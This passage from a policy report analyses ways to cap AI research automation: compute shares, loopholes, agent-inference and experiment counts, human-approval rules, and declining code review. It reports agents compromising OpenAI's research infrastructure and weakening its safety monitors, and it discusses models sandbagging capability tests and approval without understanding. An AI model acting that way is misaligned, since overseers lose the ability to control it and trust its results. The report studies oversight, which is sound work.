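and the group's assumption amounts to σ = 0.2, for an effective share of 10 percent. The result is sensitive to this guess. If half of the safety compute spilled over, the effective share would be 17.5 percent, and if all of it did, 30 percent. At the starting minimum of 5 percent for safety, even complete spillover would add only five points.

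In the successor proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place. The August post estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, so a year is also about as much time as the US could take alone. These estimates come from people who advocate the policy, and nobody has seen how fast a frontier company progresses after losing most of its research compute. A company that could run only a few experiments would probably choose them more carefully, so a 90 percent cut in compute might slow progress by less than 90 percent.

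Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to ask whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. If a full-speed race has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early lowers that chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research was at most about one percentage point better. If that holds in practice, most of the benefit of minimum shares could come from the safety minimum, and a large minimum for customers could even get in the way by reserving compute that safety research needs. But Gan's regulator can delay any capability only for a limited time, so the result is weak evidence about a cut as drastic as 64 to 5 percent. Gan also finds that committing to constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research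 will work does little harm, unless the safety research also advances capabilities, as the AI Futures Project expects it to.

### Loopholes

A company that expects the rule could stockpile training data in advance, for example by running its models for months to produce practice problems and worked solutions. The AI Futures Project raises this problem when it discusses a complete pause, but offers no specific remedy. It notes that the stored data would be of limited use during a pause, because the company would have no compute for training a frontier model. Under the 70/25/5 split, however, the company could use the data in the remaining 5 percent.

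A company might also sell model access to an outside firm, which would use it to generate and grade training data and sell the results back. The compute would count as serving a customer, so the group would forbid companies to buy any AI-generated data from outside. Similarly, a company could train on the logs of its customers' conversations, which would turn part of the 70 percent into research. To prevent this, the group would ban training on customer data or on anything else the company keeps from serving customers.

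An auditor may have trouble enforcing these bans. Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no record of what they send or receive, so Dean and Larsen's log would contain their token counts but no transcripts. An auditor could see that such a customer had used a great deal of compute, but not that the customer was doing the company's research.

Lifland mentions the risk that a company will use other companies' models for its own AI research. If two companies used each other's coding agents this way, both would report more external inference, and neither would count the agents' compute as research. A ban on buying AI-generated data might cover this, but the rule would have to say that code counts as data.

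Efficiency gains are harder to forbid. Even in a full pause, engineers could keep finding ways to run models with less compute, and the companies and their customers would want them to. If a model needs only a quarter of the compute for the same work, agents can do four times as much research within the same 5 percent, with no change in the count of chip-hours. Tests of the models' capabilities might reveal the faster progress, which is one reason the group wants the government to measure capabilities as well as compute.

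### Why count compute anyway

Despite these problems, compute is easier to count than research tasks, and companies probably track it already. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, describes compute as quantifiable and concentrated in a few companies, and lists its amount and allocation among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Secret stockpiles of chips are also hard to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI chips are expensive and specialized, that frontier development needs thousands of them, and that their supply chain is concentrated.

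A limit on all capabilities compute also slows small experiments, which a limit on large training runs would miss. Lifland argues that if a government only delayed training runs, researchers would keep improving their methods with small experiments, and the next permitted run could bring a sudden jump in capability. Competitors could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in fixed percentages. Every frontier company would face the same ones, so a government couldn't use them to punish a company it disliked. If officials instead had to judge how dangerous each company was, they could punish one more easily, because nobody could prove that their judgment was biased. A company might still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could more easily prove that it had used 20 percent of its computing power where the rule allowed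 5.

This holds more for the percentages than for the categories they apply to. A hostile official could classify one company's mixed projects as capabilities research and accept a rival's as safety research. The August rule on publication leaves less room for such favoritism than a definition does, though officials would still decide which redactions to allow. Equal percentages also affect companies unequally, because a company that already devotes most of its compute to customers has much less to give up.

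### When the extra time comes

The AI Futures Project doubts that its minimum shares should stay constant. It expects that a constant percentage would add time mostly while AI is still at relatively low capability levels, when extra time is least valuable.

Suppose, for example, that at full speed AI would take eight months to go from automating software engineering to matching the best AI researchers, three more to clearly surpass them, and one more to outclass human experts at almost everything. A limit that halved the speed throughout would add twelve months, but eight of them would come in the first stage and only one in the last. The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI could contribute more to safety research and governance. Leaving the first stage unchanged and stretching the second to six months and the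 third to ten would also add twelve months, but nine of them would come in the last stage.

There are reasons to want some of the time early. The group notes that if companies can't protect their models from theft, staying longer at lower levels limits what competitors can steal or copy. Westover compares waiting for dangerous models to driving toward a cliff and braking only at the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expected. Westover is arguing against rules based on assessments of each model's risk, an approach the August post had called ideal if done well. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) also value a compute cap because it would slow research immediately, and would ideally combine it with a rule that only older models may do AI research.

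The group responds to the objection by proposing to adjust the shares as capabilities rise. Auditors would test companies' internal models, and the government would raise the minimums if progress was too fast. Auditors could score the models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and add some private tests to make the score harder to game. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the models further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared.

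The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes requiring the 25 percent safety share at a score of 205 on that index and raising the share as capabilities grow further. ptd gives the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as 169. In the AI Futures Model, AI dominates top human experts at about 210, so the requirement would take effect very late. ptd admits that the proposal isn't enough but defends it as something companies might accept.

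The August shares leave little room for this kind of adjustment. Capabilities research gets 5 percent of compute, and spillover from safety research adds the equivalent of another 5 percent. Raising the customer minimum from 70 to 75 percent would therefore end all private capabilities research but only halve the effective share. To reduce that share further, the government would have to limit the spillover or cut compute for safety research just when AI could contribute most to that research. Starting with a looser limit, such as 40 percent for capabilities, would leave more room to tighten later but would give up much of the early delay.

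## Experiments and agent inference: OpenAI's computing figures

The AI Futures Project's 70/25/5 allocation limits the computing power for capabilities research, but not how much of that work agents do on their own. A cap on autonomy could instead count only part of research compute, either what is used for experiments that agents start or what is used to run the agents themselves.

For experiments, a regulator would add up the chip-hours of every training run and test, and ask how many of them belonged to runs that no person had approved:

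autonomous experiment share = experiment compute in runs that agents launched without individual approval ÷ all experiment compute

Running the agents themselves also takes computing power, for inference, which gives a second fraction:

agent inference share = compute that runs research agents ÷ all research compute

The two shares can differ greatly. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 units of research compute a month, 950 for experiments and 50 for agents. If the agents launch 570 units' worth of experiments without asking anyone, the autonomous experiment share is 60 percent (570 of 950) and the agent inference share is 5 percent (50 of 1,000).

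### What each count misses

An agent can use a few minutes of inference to set up an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a week, so a cap on agent inference would restrict long coding sessions much more than the choice of experiments. A company close to its limit might even have people do routine coding again and save its agents for planning, where a little inference has the largest effect.

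The count also misses improvements in the agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, distinguishes two kinds of improvement. In the model, a 1 percent advance in technology raises the research that agents can do per unit of compute by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. A cap on agent inference holds the compute fixed but does not stop either improvement.

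Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest a way to estimate the size of the effect. They model the agents' total contribution as

effective AI labor = K × C^γ

where K is inference compute and C is capability, measured as e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Older estimates put γ between about 0.15 and 0.3. On these numbers, replacing a model with one that scores ten points higher is worth as much as multiplying the inference compute by 4.5 to 20, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

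A small percentage of a company's computing power can also support a very large workforce of AI agents. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives a workforce of 20 million, if agents become as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so 1 percent of that capacity would equal between 20,000 and 2 million researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands.

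The experiment share has a different weakness because it weights runs by size. A laboratory might use 60 percent of its experiment compute on one large training run that a person approved, and the rest on 4,000 small runs that agents launched alone. The autonomous share would then be 40 percent, although agents started 4,000 of the 4,001 experiments. Adding a second large run with human approval would lower the share further. The measure also ignores who does the work before and after the launch. An agent could choose the question, write the code and interpret the result, and the run would still count as human if an engineer approved the start.

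### Tagging jobs and classifying workloads

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes fourteen metrics, two of which are relevant to these counts. One of them, Metric 12, is the distribution of compute across pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. With inference used by staff outside research excluded, the agent inference share would be roughly internal inference divided by all compute except external deployment.

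The metric is mainly meant to detect automation. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, agents are probably taking over more of the research. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger.

Companies already track their compute, but sorting it is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest one classifier that tags jobs when staff or agents submit them to a computing cluster, and another that tags the logs of internal agents and chats. For the experiment share, companies would also need to record who launched each job and whether a person approved that specific run. If agents submitted jobs through a researcher's account, the log would list the researcher as the owner.

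Some work also belongs in more than one category. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems (inference) and then learns from the attempts that succeed (training). One company might record all of this as post-training, while another might record the attempts as internal inference. Chan and colleagues warn that such differences could make companies' figures impossible to compare. A cap would also give each company a reason to choose the categories that lowered its share. For instance, a company could give an agent a real research problem, call the work an evaluation and keep the result.

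Outsiders know little about the current shares. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the total compute that five large developers use for research and inference, including chips they rent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, with similar ratios at Chinese companies. They list "No data available" for inference as a share of research spending.

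Commercial secrecy explains much of this, and many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry, but a regulator couldn't use an industry total to enforce a cap on one company. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment of its research to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. But it has also chosen compute allocation as one of three measurements to publish about itself, so at least some of the split can be public.

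Metric 13 is the capital share, or compute costs as a percentage of all research spending. It is easier to obtain because companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes, and Chan and colleagues consider the result only moderately sensitive. But it combines spending on agents and experiments. Suppose a company spends $300 million on staff, $650 million on experiments and $50 million on agent inference, for a capital share of 70 percent. If it doubles its spending on agents, the share rises to 71.4 percent. If it instead buys one more training run for $300 million, the share rises to 76.9 percent with no change in what agents do. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the capital share with the distribution of compute, which can distinguish the two cases. A regulator with that distribution could calculate the agent inference share directly and wouldn't need the capital share.

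### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has published figures on the cost of agent inference, to inform the public rather than to test a cap. It reported in September that the median member of its research organization, who had made only modest use of agents at the start of the year, was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents by mid-August 2026. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) interpreted the more than tenfold gap between the two as a sign that a few people had become comfortable running many agents while most remained hesitant.

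These two points also set a minimum for the average. If a tenth of the staff use at least $7,000 a day and another four tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940. It could be far higher, because neither point puts an upper limit on the heaviest users' spending.

The amounts are in API prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens. They don't show how many chip-hours the agents used or what the inference cost OpenAI. If OpenAI halved its prices, the median would fall to about $300 even if the agents did the same work. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its figures miss some agent use.

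To calculate the agent inference share from the spending, a regulator would need that spending in units of compute and OpenAI's total research compute. The experiment share is even harder to calculate. OpenAI reports that in August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and that its available compute also grew significantly. It doesn't report how many of those experiments were launched by agents or approved by a person.

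### The restrictions of July and August 2026

OpenAI's figures offer some evidence of what happens when a company limits one category of research compute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted some of its work for security reasons and then reported what it used the chips for instead. This is close to a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes the conditions they want to study.

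On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. (Containers are isolated software environments for running programs.) It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

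The second restriction applied only to Astra-class models. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI began to require higher-security research environments for it. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease.

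OpenAI doesn't give the Astra class's share of the total, but these three numbers imply it. Let a be that share before August 7. The decrease was then 0.592a and the increase 0.172(1 − a), so

0.172(1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592a

and a is about 0.255. If the total was 100 units before the restriction, the week looked like this:

| Chips allocated to reinforcement learning | Before August 7 | The following week |
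|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restricted class had held about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. The 85 percent offset is rounded, but the results change little if the true figure was between 80 and 90 percent. In that range, Astra's share was 24 to 27 percent and the total fell by 1 to 3 percent.

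OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and says researchers also described finding other uses for compute that the new rules kept them from using on Astra. If so, the restriction achieved its purpose by greatly reducing work on a possibly dangerous model, but it did little to slow research in general. The chips stayed in use, though they may have produced less progress per chip because work on other models was presumably the researchers' second choice.

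A cap on either of the narrower shares could have the same effect. A company that had to cut the experiments agents launch alone could give the chips to experiments that people approve, and one that had to cut agent inference could run more experiments. Reassigning the chips also makes a cap on a share easier to meet. Astra's share fell from 25.5 to 10.6 percent of the total, but if OpenAI had left the freed chips idle, it would have fallen only to 12.2 percent of a smaller total. A government that wanted to slow research would need to limit the total as well, or decide where the freed compute may go.

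One week is weak evidence, though, and this week was unusual. From July 20 to August 6, most of the Astra compute went to runs that tested safety and security improvements, so the baseline wasn't ordinary research. Some of those tests may have been about to finish anyway. Teams were also still recovering from the July shutdown, so some of the increase in work on other models might have happened even without the August rule.

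The figures also cover only certain reinforcement learning workloads, so they wouldn't show chips that could have moved to or from pre-training, evaluation or agent inference. They count the chips OpenAI allocated, not what the research achieved. A longer restriction might have worked differently as teams moved their Astra work into the secure environments. OpenAI also restricted a class of models, regardless of how much of the work on them was done by people or agents. A limit on unapproved experiments might displace less compute if people couldn't approve replacements fast enough, or more if they approved them without reviewing them.

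### Do experiments hold back progress?

Whether AI research is limited by labor or by experiments determines which count matters more for the speed of progress. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a fully automated company. Each employee would have 30 digital copies that could think 30 times as fast as a person, providing 900 times as much intellectual labor. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queued for chips.

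The five researchers still expected progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast, though they were very uncertain. The copies could remove bugs, watch every run and stop failing ones early. They could also run many more small experiments, which are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher pointed out that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The five also disagreed about how much better the choice of experiments could get. One thought good researchers already approach a limit set by noise in the data, while another thought a few experiments provide most of the value and the copies might find more of them.

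The sample is small and biased, with five people drawn from the interviewers' own professional networks. Forethought describes them as most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place before agents wrote most of the code at these companies.

Economists would put the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In a standard formula that gives labor L and experiment compute E equal weight,

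research effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If labor (L), experiment compute (E) and research effort all start at 1, multiplying labor by 900 while holding experiment compute fixed raises research effort to about 2 when σ is 0.5, 30 when σ is 1 and 240 when σ is 2. The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 would correspond to a σ between 0.5 and 1, which makes labor and compute complements, so adding more of one helps less unless the other also increases.

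Which cap could slow research depends on this difference. In the 900-fold scenario with σ at 0.5, halving the labor has almost no effect on research effort, while halving experiment compute cuts effort in half. With σ at 2, halving the labor cuts effort by almost half, while halving experiment compute cuts it by only 2 percent. A cap on agent inference would do little to slow research if experiments are the bottleneck. But a cap on the autonomous share of experiments might not slow it much either, because a company could keep its total the same by approving more of them.

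Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. Estimates depend partly on whether useful experiments must get bigger as the largest training runs do. If they must, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't set off an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

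Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. But it argues, in a forum post with the same title, that labor can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists have found for inputs in other fields. It concludes that there is a good chance compute wouldn't slow the explosion until its late stages.

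The 2026 work hasn't settled the dispute. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated research might improve the extrapolations. Agents might also find cheaper experiments, or improvements that need no experiments at all. They call for more data, especially on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and agents. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies hold some of these figures, co-wrote the paper. OpenAI says that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks diminish.

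A published figure for spending on agents would also help readers estimate roughly how much a slightly tighter cap would slow research. Cunningham and colleagues derive the result that makes this possible. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the share it spends on an input, expressed as a fraction, equals the percentage by which research effort rises when it uses 1 percent more of that input. If agent inference took 5 percent of the whole research budget, including wages, cutting it by a tenth would therefore lower research effort by about half a percent. The result holds only for small changes, and a company may misjudge what its agents are worth.

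A direct test would give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and that a company could save money by varying the number of AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

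## Decisions: the rule of human approval

An agent can choose a laboratory's next big training run while using almost no computing power, so a cap on compute may miss the choice. A cap on decisions would count it. The best-known rule of this kind comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed that AI systems should be able to copy or improve themselves only with "explicit human approval and assistance". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the signatories.

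The rule is one of five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also covers the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a company couldn't avoid it by having an agent train a successor instead of changing itself. Agents could still train small test models on their own, since these are less capable than the agents. It is less clear whether an agent improves itself when it speeds up the software it runs on by 3 percent.

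The rule requires human assistance as well as approval, so a person who approves a plan and then leaves the agents to carry it out has met only half of it. The signatories don't say how much help is enough. The rule also covers what a system is able to do. Read strictly, it would require a company to block its agents from training a successor, not just tell them to ask first. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems won't break the rule. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show this to the authorities in their own countries.

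### Four safeguards

A year after the Beijing meeting, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval were still unclear. They had brought together 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government for a two-day workshop. The group didn't define approval but agreed on four safeguards that companies should have in place by the time AI reaches either of two thresholds.

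A company reaches the first threshold when agents automate most of its research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where giving up its agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models. They should also have tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, such as by starting an unauthorized training run.

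At the second threshold, agents can bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to develop new weapons of mass destruction, within about a year. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, companies should promptly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and their security should be strong enough to keep people and AI systems from stealing the models.

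The Beijing rule depends most on understanding and detection. A person can't meaningfully approve a training run without understanding it, and without detection a company would know only about the runs its agents submitted. Security matters too, because nobody can approve what a model does after it has copied itself to an outside server. Clymer and colleagues add that developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems, which would rule out approving a run based only on an agent's summary.

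The safeguards are still hard to turn into a count. Clymer and colleagues don't list the decisions that need approval or say who should give it, and they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Companies also won't test directly whether they have reached the first threshold, because that would require laying off half of their researchers.

### A cap of zero

A cap on decisions would limit this fraction:

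autonomous decision share = consequential decisions agents make without human approval ÷ all consequential decisions

The Beijing rule requires human approval for every decision to copy or improve an AI system or to create one at least as capable. That caps the share of such decisions made without approval at zero, so a company gains nothing by adding easy decisions for people to make. The regulator still has to define which decisions the rule covers and what counts as approval.

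A graduated version would let agents make some decisions alone. A regulator might, for example, still require human approval for every model release and every run that uses more than 1 percent of the company's research compute. Agents could start up to 20 percent of medium-sized runs and any number of small ones without approval.

A percentage cap doesn't suit the largest decisions because there are too few of them. If a laboratory makes 12 in a quarter, each is more than 8 percent of the total, so a 5 percent cap would bar agents from making any. Percentages work better for medium-sized runs, but the company can again inflate the total. Under a 20 percent cap, if people start 80 such runs a month and agents start 20, the company can allow its agents ten more by having people approve another 40 unnecessary runs. It could also divide a set of experiments into batches just small enough to escape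 the limit. A large training run is harder to divide because ten small models can't replace one large one.

One approval can also cover many later choices. Suppose an engineer approves a program that starts a new run whenever the last one beats a certain score. The program might start 300 runs, and the log would show one human decision. Counting every run as autonomous seems closer to the purpose of the Beijing rule, but it would also count runs started by simple scripts that engineers used long before AI agents, such as one that restarts a failed job. A regulator could let an approval expire after a set number of runs or amount of compute.

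### Surveys and permission lists

Two of the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues could supply the data. Metric 7 is a survey about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or releasing a model. A company could attach it to the forms that staff already fill in when they sign off on a large run. For each decision, staff would tick every statement that applies:

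- AI produced the options that people chose from.
- AI supplied analysis that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- People adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes.
- AI pointed out a risk that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial the AI system was and describe how people oversaw it.

The five statements don't form a scale, so a regulator would have to decide which of them make a decision autonomous. Suppose people sign off on all 20 major decisions in a quarter, an agent drafted the memo for 17 of them, and people adopted the agent's recommendation unchanged for 12. The autonomous share could be 0, 85 or 60 percent, depending on which of these facts the regulator counts. The last statement shouldn't count toward a cap, because an agent that warns people about a risk helps them oversee the research. Adopting a recommendation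 is more ambiguous, since a person may have spent a week checking it or may not have checked it at all.

Metric 14 is a list of what agents may do and how much human review each action needs. It covers actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. Chan and colleagues consider it easier to collect than the survey, because a company that uses agents must set their permissions anyway. The list also fits the Beijing wording better, because an inspector can see what an agent could do alone before the agent does it, while the survey covers only past decisions. But the list doesn't show how often agents use their permissions, so a cap would need the survey too.

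Companies would have to choose which decisions to include, because Chan and colleagues don't specify them. A company that counted only final training runs and releases could let agents decide everything that leads up to them, including which data to use and which safety tests to run. If every company drew up its own list, a regulator couldn't compare the companies. But a common list would need entries specific enough to be meaningful and general enough to fit laboratories that organize their work differently.

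The answers also depend on researchers being honest. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations, and a cap would give them a legal reason to do so as well. A researcher could ask an agent which of six experiments to scale up, then propose the answer in a meeting as their own idea. An auditor might discover this from the agent's chat logs, but only if allowed to read them. Publishing the answers would also reveal a company's strategy to competitors, so the answers might have to stay confidential, like the compute figures.

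In practice, managers can also depart from a permission list by granting exceptions freely or approving whatever an agent requests. A log could miss choices that nobody asked an agent to make. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring during coding jobs. OpenAI didn't yet know whether they had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

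### Why decisions matter for control

Despite these difficulties, decisions are probably the basis for a cap most closely tied to the danger of losing control. People can still say no in a laboratory where agents write all the code, provided that people choose every large run and can stop it. They lose that power if agents start and release models by themselves, even if the agents write only half the code and a count of tasks or compute might make the laboratory look less automated.

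A decision count could also show that agents had taken over the direction of research, a change the other counts might miss. The autonomous share of decisions about that direction would jump from zero to nearly 100 percent.

Large decisions are few, which makes percentages less useful but inspection easier. Inspectors could read the documents behind each decision and interview the person who approved it. Large runs are also hard to hide because they occupy thousands of chips. An auditor could compare the compute log with the approvals, and any large run without an approval would be a violation.

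A rule requiring human approval limits the speed of development only through the time people take to decide. Suppose developing a new generation of models takes 180 days, including 30 days when all other work waits while people deliberate. Even if agents did everything else instantly, development could be at most six times as fast. If people cut their deliberation to three days, it could be up to sixty times as fast, with people still approving every decision.

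Control may also depend less on a few large decisions than on thousands of small ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If agents make most of the choices in that cycle, they also determine which options people see at the end. A manager who picks one of three training recipes may never learn that an agent discarded forty others.

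In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If that is accurate and covers every consequential decision, the share of consequential decisions made autonomously was zero. In the same post, OpenAI reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even a cap of zero autonomous decisions would thus have allowed a great deal of automation. But OpenAI doesn't report how many decisions there were or how often people simply adopted an agent's recommendation.

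### Anthropic's test of the next research step

Companies will be more tempted to hand over decisions as agents get better at making them. Anthropic has tested its models on small, everyday decisions. It took records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it identified a moment when the researcher began what turned out to be a detour. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

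Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice in 51 percent of 129 such moments. Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, did so in 64 percent. With so few moments, chance alone could move either figure by eight or nine percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so these figures don't show that the model generally chooses better than a researcher. Anthropic itself warns that the comparison isn't like for like. To check whether the judge was biased, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

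The two results together allow a rough estimate for ordinary research. If a fraction f of all moments are detours and the rest are strong moves, then

share of moments when the model does better = 0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

If one move in ten is a detour, the model does better about 24 percent of the time. It would do better more than half the time only if researchers were on a detour in more than 68 percent of moments. The estimate assumes that the 20 percent figure holds for Mythos Preview and that every move is either a detour or strong, although many are surely in between. The judge may also favor suggestions from other Claude models, but the low score on the second set suggests it doesn't do so indiscriminately.

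Choosing the next step in debugging is also very different from choosing to release a model. Anthropic says people are still better than AI at judging what is worth working on, whether to believe a result and when to give up on an approach, though it expects this advantage may not last.

If people's advantage over agents in judgment does fade, a person who overrules an agent will more often replace a good step with a worse one. Staff will then have a sensible reason to accept the agent's proposals without much thought, though the log would still show that people had approved every decision.

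### Approval without understanding

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. They expect the volume of output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't follow. Some researchers at frontier companies already describe this. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore and sees colleagues coming to depend on models "even to perceive the world".

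Bodkin and colleagues studied whether reviewers have become less attentive, using 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 through June 2026. For each merged pull request (a proposed change that a project has accepted into its code), they checked whether a person other than the author had reviewed it within eight weeks. If so, they counted the comments that people had attached to particular lines. They identified AI-written changes by traces such as the signatures that coding tools leave, and separately analyzed accounts that merged 300 or more changes in a quarter.

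The last two rows of this table follow from the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish.

| Accepted changes, without the high-volume accounts | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average length of a reviewed change | 366 lines | 603 lines | 772 lines |
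| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

A log of approvals would record only the first row, which hardly moved for changes without detected AI. But comments per thousand lines fell by 54 percent for those changes. For AI-written changes, the comment rate in June 2026 was 64 percent below the 2024 level.

Reviewers' attention may have fallen less than the number of comments per line. For changes without detected AI, roughly two-thirds of the fall in comments per line comes from the changes getting longer, and the rest from reviewers writing fewer comments on each change. Some of the extra length may be program-generated files that nobody needs to read, which Bodkin and colleagues didn't exclude. Reviewers may also comment less because the code is better, or because an automated reviewer has already caught the simple mistakes.

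The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, either. Comments fell almost as much on changes without detected AI, though many of these probably involved AI that left no trace. People reviewed 20 percent of the changes from high-volume accounts in June 2026, compared with about half in early 2024. But in repositories active throughout the study, the June figure was 44 percent, so much of the drop seems to come from newer projects. Bodkin and colleagues call the falling comment rates "suggestive of reduced attention", and the data support little more than that. They also note that frontier companies' private research differs from open-source work in several ways.

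Frontier companies face at least as much pressure on review. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers' review hours stayed the same, each line would get an eighth as much time. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Automated review can therefore make code safer even as people read less of it. But if a person approves a change because Claude found no fault with it, the company's control over its agents depends on another system of the same kind.

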